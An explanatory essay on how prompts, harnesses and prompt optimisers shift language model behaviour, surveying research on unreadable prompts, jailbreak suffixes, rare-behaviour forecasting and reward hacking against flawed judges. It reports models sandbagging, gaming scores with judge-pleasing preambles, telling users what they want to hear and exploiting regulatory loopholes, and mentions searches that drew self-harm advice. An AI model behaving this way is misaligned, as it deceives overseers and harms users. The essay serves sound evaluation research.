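*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using soft prompts to measure how much context a behaviour needs when the context can be anything the network can read. Its "conditional distance" is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the loss on a task below a chosen threshold. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which extra vectors stop helping.

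The table gives his losses, in nats per token, for the largest model he tested on each task. A loss of 0.7 means a typical probability of about one half for each correct token.

| Task | Model | 0 vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | Pythia 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | Pythia 410M | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
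| Predict ordinary text | Pythia 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Find a path on a small board | Pythia 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | Pythia 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Undo chat training | TinyLlama 1.1B | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

The largest move is in the first row. Without a soft prompt, the model gave each token of the endless repetition a probability of about 2.5 in a billion. A soft prompt of one vector raised that to 85%, and four vectors raised it to 99.97%. Language models have circuits for repeating patterns, and it took hardly any context to switch them on. Repeating the nine-token string was also possible but took far more vectors.

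Ordinary text prediction is a useful control because the model's original training had already optimised it for this task on the same data. No soft prompt improved the result. Nordby suggests that an unexplained improvement on this test in a powerful model would be a warning sign, because it could mean the model had been predicting less well than it was able to.

To undo chat training, he searched for vectors that would make a chat model predict web text as well as the model it came from. The gap was initially only 0.025 nats per token, and 64 vectors closed about two thirds of it when both models had soft prompts. The chat model kept some of its habits, such as starting dialogues. In sample conversations, it also became far more willing to behave questionably while playing the assistant, although the search had never rewarded that.

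The measure is harder to interpret for chess. The loss kept falling up to several hundred vectors, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby thinks the vectors mostly captured surface features such as the notation. A few hundred vectors can store a good deal of information about the training games, so the loss may have fallen because the soft prompt added information, rather than because it drew out a skill the model already had. The earlier result that soft prompts made an untrained network predict coin flips raises the same doubt.

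Soft prompts also overstate what text can do. With 16 bits for each number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has as many possible settings as a prompt of about 4,200 tokens, so the counting limit barely restricts it. A distance of one vector could correspond to a few words or to no text at all. Nordby's counts could also err in the opposite direction, because he ran everything on one consumer graphics card and most tasks stopped before training had converged. That is probably why 64 vectors did worse than 16 at finding paths. His counts are best treated as rough rankings of how accessible different behaviours are in small models.

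### One model, two scores

We can see how much context matters to a current model without running an optimiser. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI system must work out without instructions. A harness is the software that runs the model during a game and decides what goes into its context at each turn. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

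In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model decides which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The two headline scores used different reasoning-effort settings. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Adapter. With effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Adapter with no reasoning effort beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. For this model, changing how the software handled context raised the score more than increasing reasoning effort did.

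The gap in scores can't be converted into nats, so it doesn't measure how far context can move a model from its typical behaviour. Small changes at each step can add up to a large difference in results. If a game takes 100 correct steps, a model that gets each one right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61% of games, while one that gets each right 99.99% of the time finishes 99%. If we count only whether each step succeeds, the drift between the two is 0.45 nats over the whole game, half of what best-of-ten added in the invoice example. The real drift between Astra's two contexts could be much larger or smaller than this.

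It also isn't obvious which harness should serve as the anchor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained and long histories condensed, so the higher score came from the context closer to the model's training. Measuring the distance between the two contexts would require comparing the probabilities the model gives to the same actions in each.

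## Are the contexts a search finds ones that people would write?

A search for prompts that change a model's behaviour may find a paragraph that a customer could have typed, or a string of word fragments that nobody has ever typed. The two can be equally improbable, but training prepares a model for them very differently.

A language model first learns to predict text, so a context shapes the network in proportion to how often it occurs in training. Write h(y|x) for the probability that people continue the text x with y, and τ(x) for the share of training contexts that are exactly x. The model's average prediction error, beyond what no predictor could avoid, is

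Σ τ(x) · KL(h(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)).

If this total is at most ε, the divergence for any single context x is at most ε/τ(x). With ε = 0.1 nats and a context that makes up one hundred-millionth of the training contexts, that limit is ten million nats, which is too high to constrain the model in practice. So even after a rare but natural text, the model depends on generalisation from similar texts. Perhaps nobody has written to a beekeeper about an unpaid invoice for jam jars, but people have written many reminders and a lot about beekeepers. We could also ask a few hundred people to write the letter and compare theirs with the model's.

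A string of random fragments has few such neighbours, and people have no settled way of continuing it. Because people never write such strings, h(y|x) in the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The model still gives every possible output a probability, but we can't say whether an output is typical of what people would write after the string.

### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

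Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They then searched for a different prompt that would make those replies as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the KL divergence of the original prompt's replies from the new prompt's. The search used gradients to swap one token at a time, and it worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original instruction.

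The prompts were mostly garbled, with a few relevant words. For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned fragments ending in "of stars efect". The divergence was 4.4 nats, so a typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt. GPT-4's readable guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3 nats, which made a typical reply about 12 million times less likely. Across the 100 instructions, the search had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time. A paraphrase can diverge this much because small changes in style add up over every token of a reply.

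A divergence can be small in one direction and large in the other, as with the imitators that Cohen and colleagues describe. A garbled prompt could, 1% of the time, make the model write something the original never would, and the divergence would be only 0.01 nats. A divergence of 4.4 nats is compatible with a prompt that reproduces the original's behaviour only 1.2% of the time. We therefore can't judge from this figure whether the outputs look ordinary, so somebody has to read them.

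Melamed and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well the replies to the garbled prompts answered the original instructions. On Vicuna-7B, 71 of the 100 got the top mark and 7 got the lowest. The same prompts also worked on models not used in the search. 75% got the top mark on Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the 14 models tested that fell below half. So the prompts apparently rely on something that models have in common, and a person can search on an open model and use the result on a closed one.

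Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract information from such strings. They shuffled the words of a natural text, inserted symbols and then swapped tokens to find the string that two open models were most likely to translate back into the original. They then asked other models plain questions about the garbled text. One set of texts described invented entities, so that the models could not answer from memory, and the other consisted of simple mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search.

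| Version of the text | Invented facts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable string found by the search | 80% | 54% |

In the control, shown in the middle row, much of the accuracy survives shuffling, so some of what looks like a hidden language is leftover keywords. The search still adds about 26 percentage points on each set. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, those from the original text generally affected the network's internal state more than the noise around them did. As the network read the question, its representation of the string also moved closer to that of the original sentence. A search that could not use the original words did much worse.

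Chat training doesn't explain this ability. Before chat training, Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the garbled mathematics problems when its context also included eight ordinary worked examples, compared with 87% of the originals.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied what the individual tokens do. They collected 208 ten-token strings that each made the open model Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some of these were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords that only closely related tokens could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

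The last token of a prompt could almost never be replaced. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens within the prompts never occurred in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the output's first token was about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts depend on all their tokens more than natural prompts do. They replaced each token with a single marker for unknown words, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement between their results.

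These results suggest a tighter version of the joint anchor, the one that covers contexts as well as outputs. Suppose an unreadable context x* has a readable counterpart x′, and no output is more than c times as likely under x* as under x′. Then

p(A|x*) ≤ c · p(A|x′) ≤ c · P(A)/μ(x′).

The ceiling then no longer depends on how improbable the exact string is. For a 20-token piece of gibberish, it would fall from the earlier 10^94 to c/μ(x′), which could be quite small if x′ is a common request. But c depends on the output whose probability rises the most, and none of these experiments measured c.

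All three also chose ordinary text as the search target, so their results show that unreadable strings can produce normal behaviour, but not that they seldom produce anything else. Both Melamed's and Duan's papers cite the best-known counterexample, a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues in which an unreadable suffix made safety-trained models write objectionable text. That text was harmful but readable, and a person could have written it. In the mixture picture, the suffix brought out a bad source that was already there. It is harder to test whether a meaningless string can also bring out behaviour that belongs to no source, because the tester would first have to specify that behaviour as the search's target.

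### Does asking for more ability also ask for more danger?

Searches that have a language model write the prompts usually return readable text, so the concern is the request it contains. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn starts with a prompt that describes the model as a good person with a task to accomplish. The model will probably describe what a decent person would do, although it might continue as somebody who only thinks they are good. A model used this way is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because hardly anyone in its base distribution would do either.

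Adding "extremely capable" to the description makes both good work and bad outcomes more likely. Jermyn's example is a biologist who invents a valuable technology with an unintended side effect, such as making engineered pandemics more likely. He grants that people who gain new abilities pose the same problem. Drawing many outputs and keeping the best goes further. The model may then write as the same biologist on the best day of their life, as a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist.

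One reader pointed out in reply that a quantilizer only has to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all. Another noted that the guarantee holds only if there is an upper limit on the gap between each action's proxy score and its real value.

A third proposed asking only for the research of a pretty good biologist, while feeding the model's outputs back into its training so that "pretty good" comes to mean better research over time. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from a human-like author to an AI-like one, but he found it totally plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model. An agent that fills its context with its own best past work follows a similar path without retraining.

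The deceptive AI in Jermyn's example relates to a broader claim by Hubinger and colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), that a request for superhuman text may lead a model to predict an AI author. Suppose AI systems wrote one in 10,000 of the relevant texts. If one human text in a thousand and one AI text in ten reach the requested quality, then by Bayes' rule the odds of an AI author are still only 1 to 100. If one human text in ten million and one AI text in a hundred reach it, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of an AI. This can happen even if the prompt doesn't mention AI. We know roughly what good human biologists are like, but the predicted AI could have any aims that the training text makes plausible.

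Both arguments treat a prompt as evidence about who wrote the text, which is only partly right for a chat model. Developers train such a model to answer as one particular character, an AI assistant, so the default author is an AI even when the prompt does not ask for superhuman work. The remaining question is whether an unusual request can make the model answer as a different AI from the one the developers tested, such as a scheming AI from science fiction.

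Post-training doesn't rule that out. In the persona experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, answered like a psychopath after enough examples. But those examples were the persona's own answers. A request for excellent work is weaker evidence about character, and an assistant can treat it as just an instruction to try harder.

Jermyn's trade-off also looks weaker for the kinds of prompts that searches return. The largest gains described earlier came from information about the task, such as the names of the categories in a bank's customer questions or advice on which document to look for next. Neither is evidence that the author is more powerful. Such prompts also give no reason to expect an agent to have worse aims, though a more effective agent can still do more damage if its aims are bad.

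A direct test would give a model the same tasks under prompts that ask for different levels of ability, then measure both its success and its misconduct. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) developed methods that would suit this test in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of a model's environment, six strategic and six non-strategic, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to unsanctioned behaviour.

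The closest experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The prompts cover a wide range of natural contexts, but they were not designed to vary the ability requested, and the researchers warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

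### How much of ordinary use do such contexts make up?

A prompt may be readable and still almost never occur. The simplest check is for a developer to define a family of contexts in advance, such as requests for scientific work beyond any human's ability, and use a classifier to count how often it appears in ten million logged queries. If a reliable classifier finds none, the family could still account for up to 300 of a billion daily queries, at 95% confidence.

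Counting works poorly when the family is very rare, and not at all when nobody knows which contexts to look for. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies low probability estimation, the problem of estimating the chance of an event too rare to show up in a sample, given a model and an exact distribution of inputs.

One answer, importance sampling, turns a search into a measurement of frequency. Let s(x) be the probability that the search tries the context x. The overall probability of an event A can then be written as an average over the search's own contexts:

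P(A) = Σ μ(x) · p(A|x) = Σ s(x) · [μ(x)/s(x)] · p(A|x).

Each success is weighted by the context's probability in natural use divided by its probability in the search. In the earlier worked example, a search that always returns x* has s(x*) = 1. The context has a natural probability of 10^−8 and produces A half the time, so it contributes 5 × 10^−9, which is the correct value.

The method is correct on average if the search has some chance of trying every context that produces A. A search that misses the most important contexts will usually give an estimate that is too low. The method also needs values for both μ(x) and s(x). The probability of ending at a particular prompt is very hard to calculate for a prompt optimiser that reads error messages and rewrites text.

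Wu and Hilton avoided this difficulty by using artificial inputs with independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order. They estimated the probability that a chosen token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs through three small transformers to find the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 65,000 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find one where the chosen token came top.

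They tested two searches. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token makes the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients, so it can find combinations of tokens. They also tested two methods that extrapolate from the network's behaviour on random inputs, without searching. The table converts each method's average squared error into a typical error factor, where 10 means an estimate ten times too high or too low.

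| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Recombined internal states | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Search, each token separately | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Search, whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The searches clearly help, but an error factor of five on a four-layer model is only a modest success. Even that figure overstates how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Somebody estimating a real one-in-a-billion risk wouldn't have those probabilities. The experiment also covers only single tokens, while the behaviours people worry about may take thousands.

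The method in the third row of the table needs no example of the event. It records the network's final internal state for 65,536 random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would make the target token rank first. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

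Wu and Hilton explain the appeal of estimating how often an output occurs with the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search would never find an input that produces a particular code, but we can estimate how often that code appears by treating the codes as random. Such estimates might also detect misbehaviour that a model shows only when given a password no search can guess.

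### Forecasting from a small sample of queries

The straight-line method of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* needs only a sample of queries. If p is the highest probability of a bad reply among them, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is 10^−12 for 100 queries and 10^−8 for 1,000. The exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so p would be about 0.4% for a million queries and about 9% for a hundred million.

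The earlier figure of 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten came from one favourable setting. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are usually worse for safety than ones that are too high. These were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

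The researchers also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries gets a bad reply, when each query with its own probability p_i is answered once:

1 − Π (1 − p_i).

The chance of at least one bad reply can be large even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad reply, the probability of at least one is 63%. The forecasts of this probability made from a thousand queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

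Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for dangerous instructions, because software can compute that probability directly. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

The largest test sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples, so a forecast for a billion queries would require extending a straight line well past the range anyone has checked. The frequencies are also for queries that a language model wrote, and real users may write quite different ones.

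### Searching for prompts that sound realistic

Another approach is to make the search produce plausible contexts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open models such as Llama and Qwen. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, its "propensity bound" is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies match a plain-language description.

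Such a search has trouble getting started, because nearly every early prompt gets no bad reply and therefore no reward. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that Transluce draws replies from a separate "proposal" model instead, which gives a smoother reward. A standard inequality shows how this can work. If q is any distribution over replies that all show the behaviour A, then

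log p(A|x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p(·|x)).

The proposal model serves as q. The search can then favour prompts that make the proposal model's replies more probable under the tested model, much as prompt searches that use a model's probabilities do. If A has a probability of one in a million, the bound is exact when q matches the tested model's bad replies exactly. When q is off by two nats, the bound is about one in seven million, which is too low but still useful.

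One of the prompts found this way came from a simulated user in deep distress, and Qwen's reply advised the user to injure themselves. A real person could plausibly write that message, which makes the result more worrying than the same reply to a string of gibberish. The inequality gives a lower limit on p(A|x) for the prompts the search has learned to generate, but it does not measure how often people write them, so μ(x) has to be estimated separately.

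Automated test suites also don't measure how often their scenarios occur in ordinary use. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released Bloom, a tool that generates scenarios for a behaviour such as self-preservation, and used it to compare 16 frontier models. Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. This is a good way to compare models on the same scenarios, but to estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often users create similar situations.

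### What does a successful search prove?

A successful search proves that a context exists under which the model does A. Anyone can confirm this by running the context again. They should use fresh samples, because the samples used to select the best prompt overestimate its rate of A. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts with ten samples each, and the true rate of A is 1% for every prompt. The best prompt will almost certainly show A in at least two of its ten samples, an apparent rate of 20% or more. Järviniemi and colleagues take explicit measures against this kind of circular analysis.

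The same result provides almost no information about frequency. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that an optimiser can find cases too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. Anthropic similarly describes its own experiments on misbehaving agents as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents.

A search doesn't show how often people would write the prompt it finds. How much this matters depends on who supplies the prompt. If customers type their own, a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a trillion queries is a minor problem, at least until somebody publishes it. If the developer runs the search and puts the resulting prompt into every request, it doesn't matter how rarely people would write it. The invoice firm only needs to know how often the model writes threats under its new prompt, and 300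 fresh drafts would measure the 30% rate to within about five percentage points.

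## What happens when the search follows a flawed score?

The search that found the invoice firm's new prompt scored prompts only by how fast customers paid. A search will use any pattern that raises its score, even one that raises it only because the score is flawed.

Suppose the firm adds a second language model as a judge, to fail any reminder that isn't courteous. The judge is accurate except that it passes every letter that opens by thanking the customer for their business, even if the rest is a threat. Hardly any threats written under the ordinary prompt open that way, so the judge makes no mistakes when the firm tests it on 500 ordinary reminders. The firm then starts a prompt search from the debt-collector prompt. The model that revises the prompt receives each draft with the judge's verdict, and adds a rule that every letter must begin with thanks. All the threats now pass, and the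 rule applies to every customer from then on.

The test on 500 reminders measured the judge's accuracy under x0, the ordinary prompt. A search that moves to x* gives the judge kinds of letters that nobody tested it on. Best-of-n could exploit the same weakness only if one of the n drafts happened to combine thanks with a threat, whereas a prompt search can write that combination into the instruction.

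"Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting its flaws. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### A judge's vocabulary becomes an instruction

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of prompt optimisation in a commercial system whose agents reviewed contracts. The agents flagged faulty clauses and explained the faults, and a language-model judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer. The optimiser changed an agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the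 agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

This is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, about an internal system that outsiders can't rerun. The figures come from single runs with one family of models. The suites that scored explanations separately had only 9 to 19 cases each. In a suite that small, a rate of 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, but 80% of 13 isn't a whole number. The two rates therefore either cover different numbers of cases or pool several suites. The report is good evidence that this kind of exploit happens, but it tells us little about how large the effect usually is.

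Errors unrelated to a judge's taste also misdirected the same system. In one early run, the optimiser was improving a prompt for rating software from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rating guide with a placeholder. The model then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Human ratings cluster nearer to 3 than the model's original ratings did, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection step therefore picked the placeholder prompt, a mistake that a human audit caught.

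In another run, a data bug mislabelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In an ordinary evaluation, the wrong label would have affected the score for only one case, but here it removed the agent's skill at checking tax clauses.

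Improving the judge was hard. Wahi compared a software judge with reference ratings for 54 code directories. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rating guide lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the guide, raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only five directories. A model had also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54. Tuning a judge's prompt is also a prompt search and can overfit in the same way. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories agreed with the human ratings on 80% of them, but with the reference ratings on only 51.9% of the full set.

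Independent evidence comes from an experiment by Biddulph and Carroll, described in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one.
- Conversations with simulated users who had mistaken or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users whose past chats showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically.
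- Word chains that the model had to build and then criticise. A language model graded the chains after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

GEPA found the exploits. In the second task, one optimised prompt told the model to look through the user's history, tell sceptical users that their suspicion was a delusion, and tell trusting users that it was objectively true. These rewards were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a search finds an exploit in ordinary work. But it shows that a standard prompt optimiser, run by other people on other tasks, can write instructions that exploit a scoring flaw.

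### Exploits that need no change to the weights

Researchers had already seen reward hacking without training in 2024, in loops that improved one output at a time. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from the same year by a different Pan, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In that study, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, which the score did not measure.

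Pan, He and colleagues tested whether a loop could also fail on the quality it was meant to improve. They took 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model edited an essay, another copy of the same model scored it from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the pair repeated this five times. Each copy had access to either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations gave 92 sequences of essays for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human annotators from a team of 23 graded each essay, using the same guide as the models.

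When GPT-3.5 both wrote and scored the text, the scores it gave rose well above those from human graders, and by the last round the human scores had started to fall. The human graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the scores were less inflated.

The study also used a second judge, the same model without access to the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could judge these essays reasonably well one at a time, but its scores became unreliable when it shared a history with the author. When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. A loop like this changes the judge's context as well as the author's, so a drift in the judge's scoring can look like an improvement in the essays.

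The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models incorrect test results while they were writing code, and found that they adapted their code to the faulty tests in a considerable number of cases. Training on deliberately corrupted feedback reduced this but did not eliminate it.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's weights finds more exploits than searching without changing them. They used 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring guide and proposed a strategy, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model simulated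 the consequences and scored them. In the iterative methods, software turned each successful loophole into a new rule and added it to the next prompt.

One set of rules rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model suggested buying a ticket to a farther city and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage and not linking a frequent-flyer account.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts. Best-of-n drew all its samples in one pass with no new rules. IterPrompt used the growing list of rules but left the model unchanged, and EvoPrompt generated new strategies from earlier ones.

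| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Reinforcement learning led on the real regulations but not on the other two sets. The paper's most quoted result, a score 25 times as high as IterPrompt's, comes from a single example about social-media engagement. The table doesn't support a general claim that training is the more dangerous method.

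The best-of-n row matters more for the anchoring argument. Sampling from the unmodified model under one prompt found over half of the real loopholes, so the model could already produce many of these strategies. This may be partly because the loopholes are public knowledge. The model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but it almost never refused when the prompt only asked for a high score. A language model decided which strategies matched which loopholes, though it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 test pairs.

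### Does moving farther do more harm?

A method that moves a model farther from its anchor doesn't necessarily do more damage. Wahi shows this in his paper on optimising scores, using a model with five possible outputs, each with an ordinary probability and a true reward. Score A overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e, while score B overrates the most common one, a, which is worthless.

| Output | Ordinary probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
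|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimisation, the average true reward is 0.309. "Bounded conditioning" represents a prompt. It multiplies the probabilities of outputs a to e by exp(t·f), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, and then rescales them to add up to one. The search picks the t between −2 and 2 that gives the highest score.

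Under score A, the search picks t = 2, which multiplies the probability of a by 0.14 and the probability of e by 55 before rescaling. After rescaling, c is at 47%, d at 28% and e at 11%, and true reward rises to 0.603. Under score B, the search picks t = −2, which raises a from 50% to 92% and lowers true reward to 0.042.

Best-of-n returns a given output with probability exactly F^n − G^n, where F is the total ordinary probability of that output and everything that scores below it, and G is the total for the lower-scoring outputs alone. The table also shows how far each case drifts from the ordinary distribution.

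| Method | Score followed | Average score | True reward | Drift, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded conditioning | A | 0.79 | 0.603 | 1.22 |
| Best of 8 | A | 0.78 | 0.680 | 1.11 |
| Best of 100 | A | 0.95 | 0.290 | 3.35 |
| Best of 1,000 | A | 1.00 | 0.102 | 5.25 |
| Bounded conditioning | B | 0.87 | 0.042 | 0.44 |
| Best of 8 | B | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.67 |

Under score A, a little selection raises true reward because it mostly replaces worthless outputs with c. With more draws, e appears often enough to be selected nearly every time, and true reward approaches 0.100. True reward follows a similar path under Wahi's stand-in for training, which can use any distribution but is subject to a KL penalty. It peaks at about 0.666 and drops to 0.398 at the weakest penalty he tried.

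Conditioning avoids this decline under score A only because Wahi capped t at 2. If the cap were 5, the search would choose t = 5, e would make up 56% of the outputs, and true reward would be 0.293, below its starting value. A freely chosen prompt has no such cap, so the example gives no reason to think prompts are safer than selection.

With one score, a move of 1.22 nats nearly doubled the true reward, while with the other, a move of only 0.44 nats destroyed most of it. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common, which limits rare outputs but doesn't help when the bad output, a, already makes up half of what the model writes. Raising the probability of a from one half to 1 takes a drift of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Staying close to the anchor gives no protection here because the anchor itself is poor.

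An even smaller example shows that a method that can drift further from its starting probabilities can be less exposed to a flawed score. Take three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0, and a score that wrongly gives the second output 1 and the others 0. One method can either leave the probabilities alone or change them to 70%, 15% and 15%, a drift of 0.280 nats. Another can leave them alone or change them to 33.3%, 40% and 26.7%, a drift of 0.013 nats. The average score can exceed the true reward by at most 1/3 under the first method, when it leaves the probabilities alone, and by at most 0.4 under the second. The first method can drift about 20 times as far, but doing so makes the overrated output less likely.

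Distance does limit one thing. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest scoring errors over all outputs, and d the drift in nats. Wahi points out that the gap between average score and true reward can then change by at most

M · √(d/2).

For conditioning under score B, the formula allows a change of up to 0.44, and the gap grew by 0.39. Under score A, it allows up to 0.78, and the gap grew by 0.20. Once d reaches 2 nats, the formula allows a change of M, which is already the largest change possible. Best-of-1,000 and constructed contexts can both go far beyond 2 nats, so the formula gives no useful limit for either.

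Wahi also proves that if one method can reach every distribution another can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large as the second's. To use this result to rank training, selection and prompting, someone would first have to show that one method's reachable distributions include another's. Even then, a search over the larger set may miss an exploit that a search over the smaller one finds.

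The harm from following a flawed score depends on which outputs the score overrates and whether the search can make them common. The gap doesn't measure this harm, because a score that is 0.3 too high for every output has a constant gap but still ranks all outputs correctly, so following it does no harm.

Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without any safeguard on three of their real regulations, and it found 70% of the known loopholes. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point changed that share only slightly. The strongest safeguard they tried, sampling with less randomness, reduced it to 57%. Three regulations are a small sample, but we would expect this result if many loopholes lie close to the model's ordinary behaviour.

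### Does a readable prompt give the exploit away?

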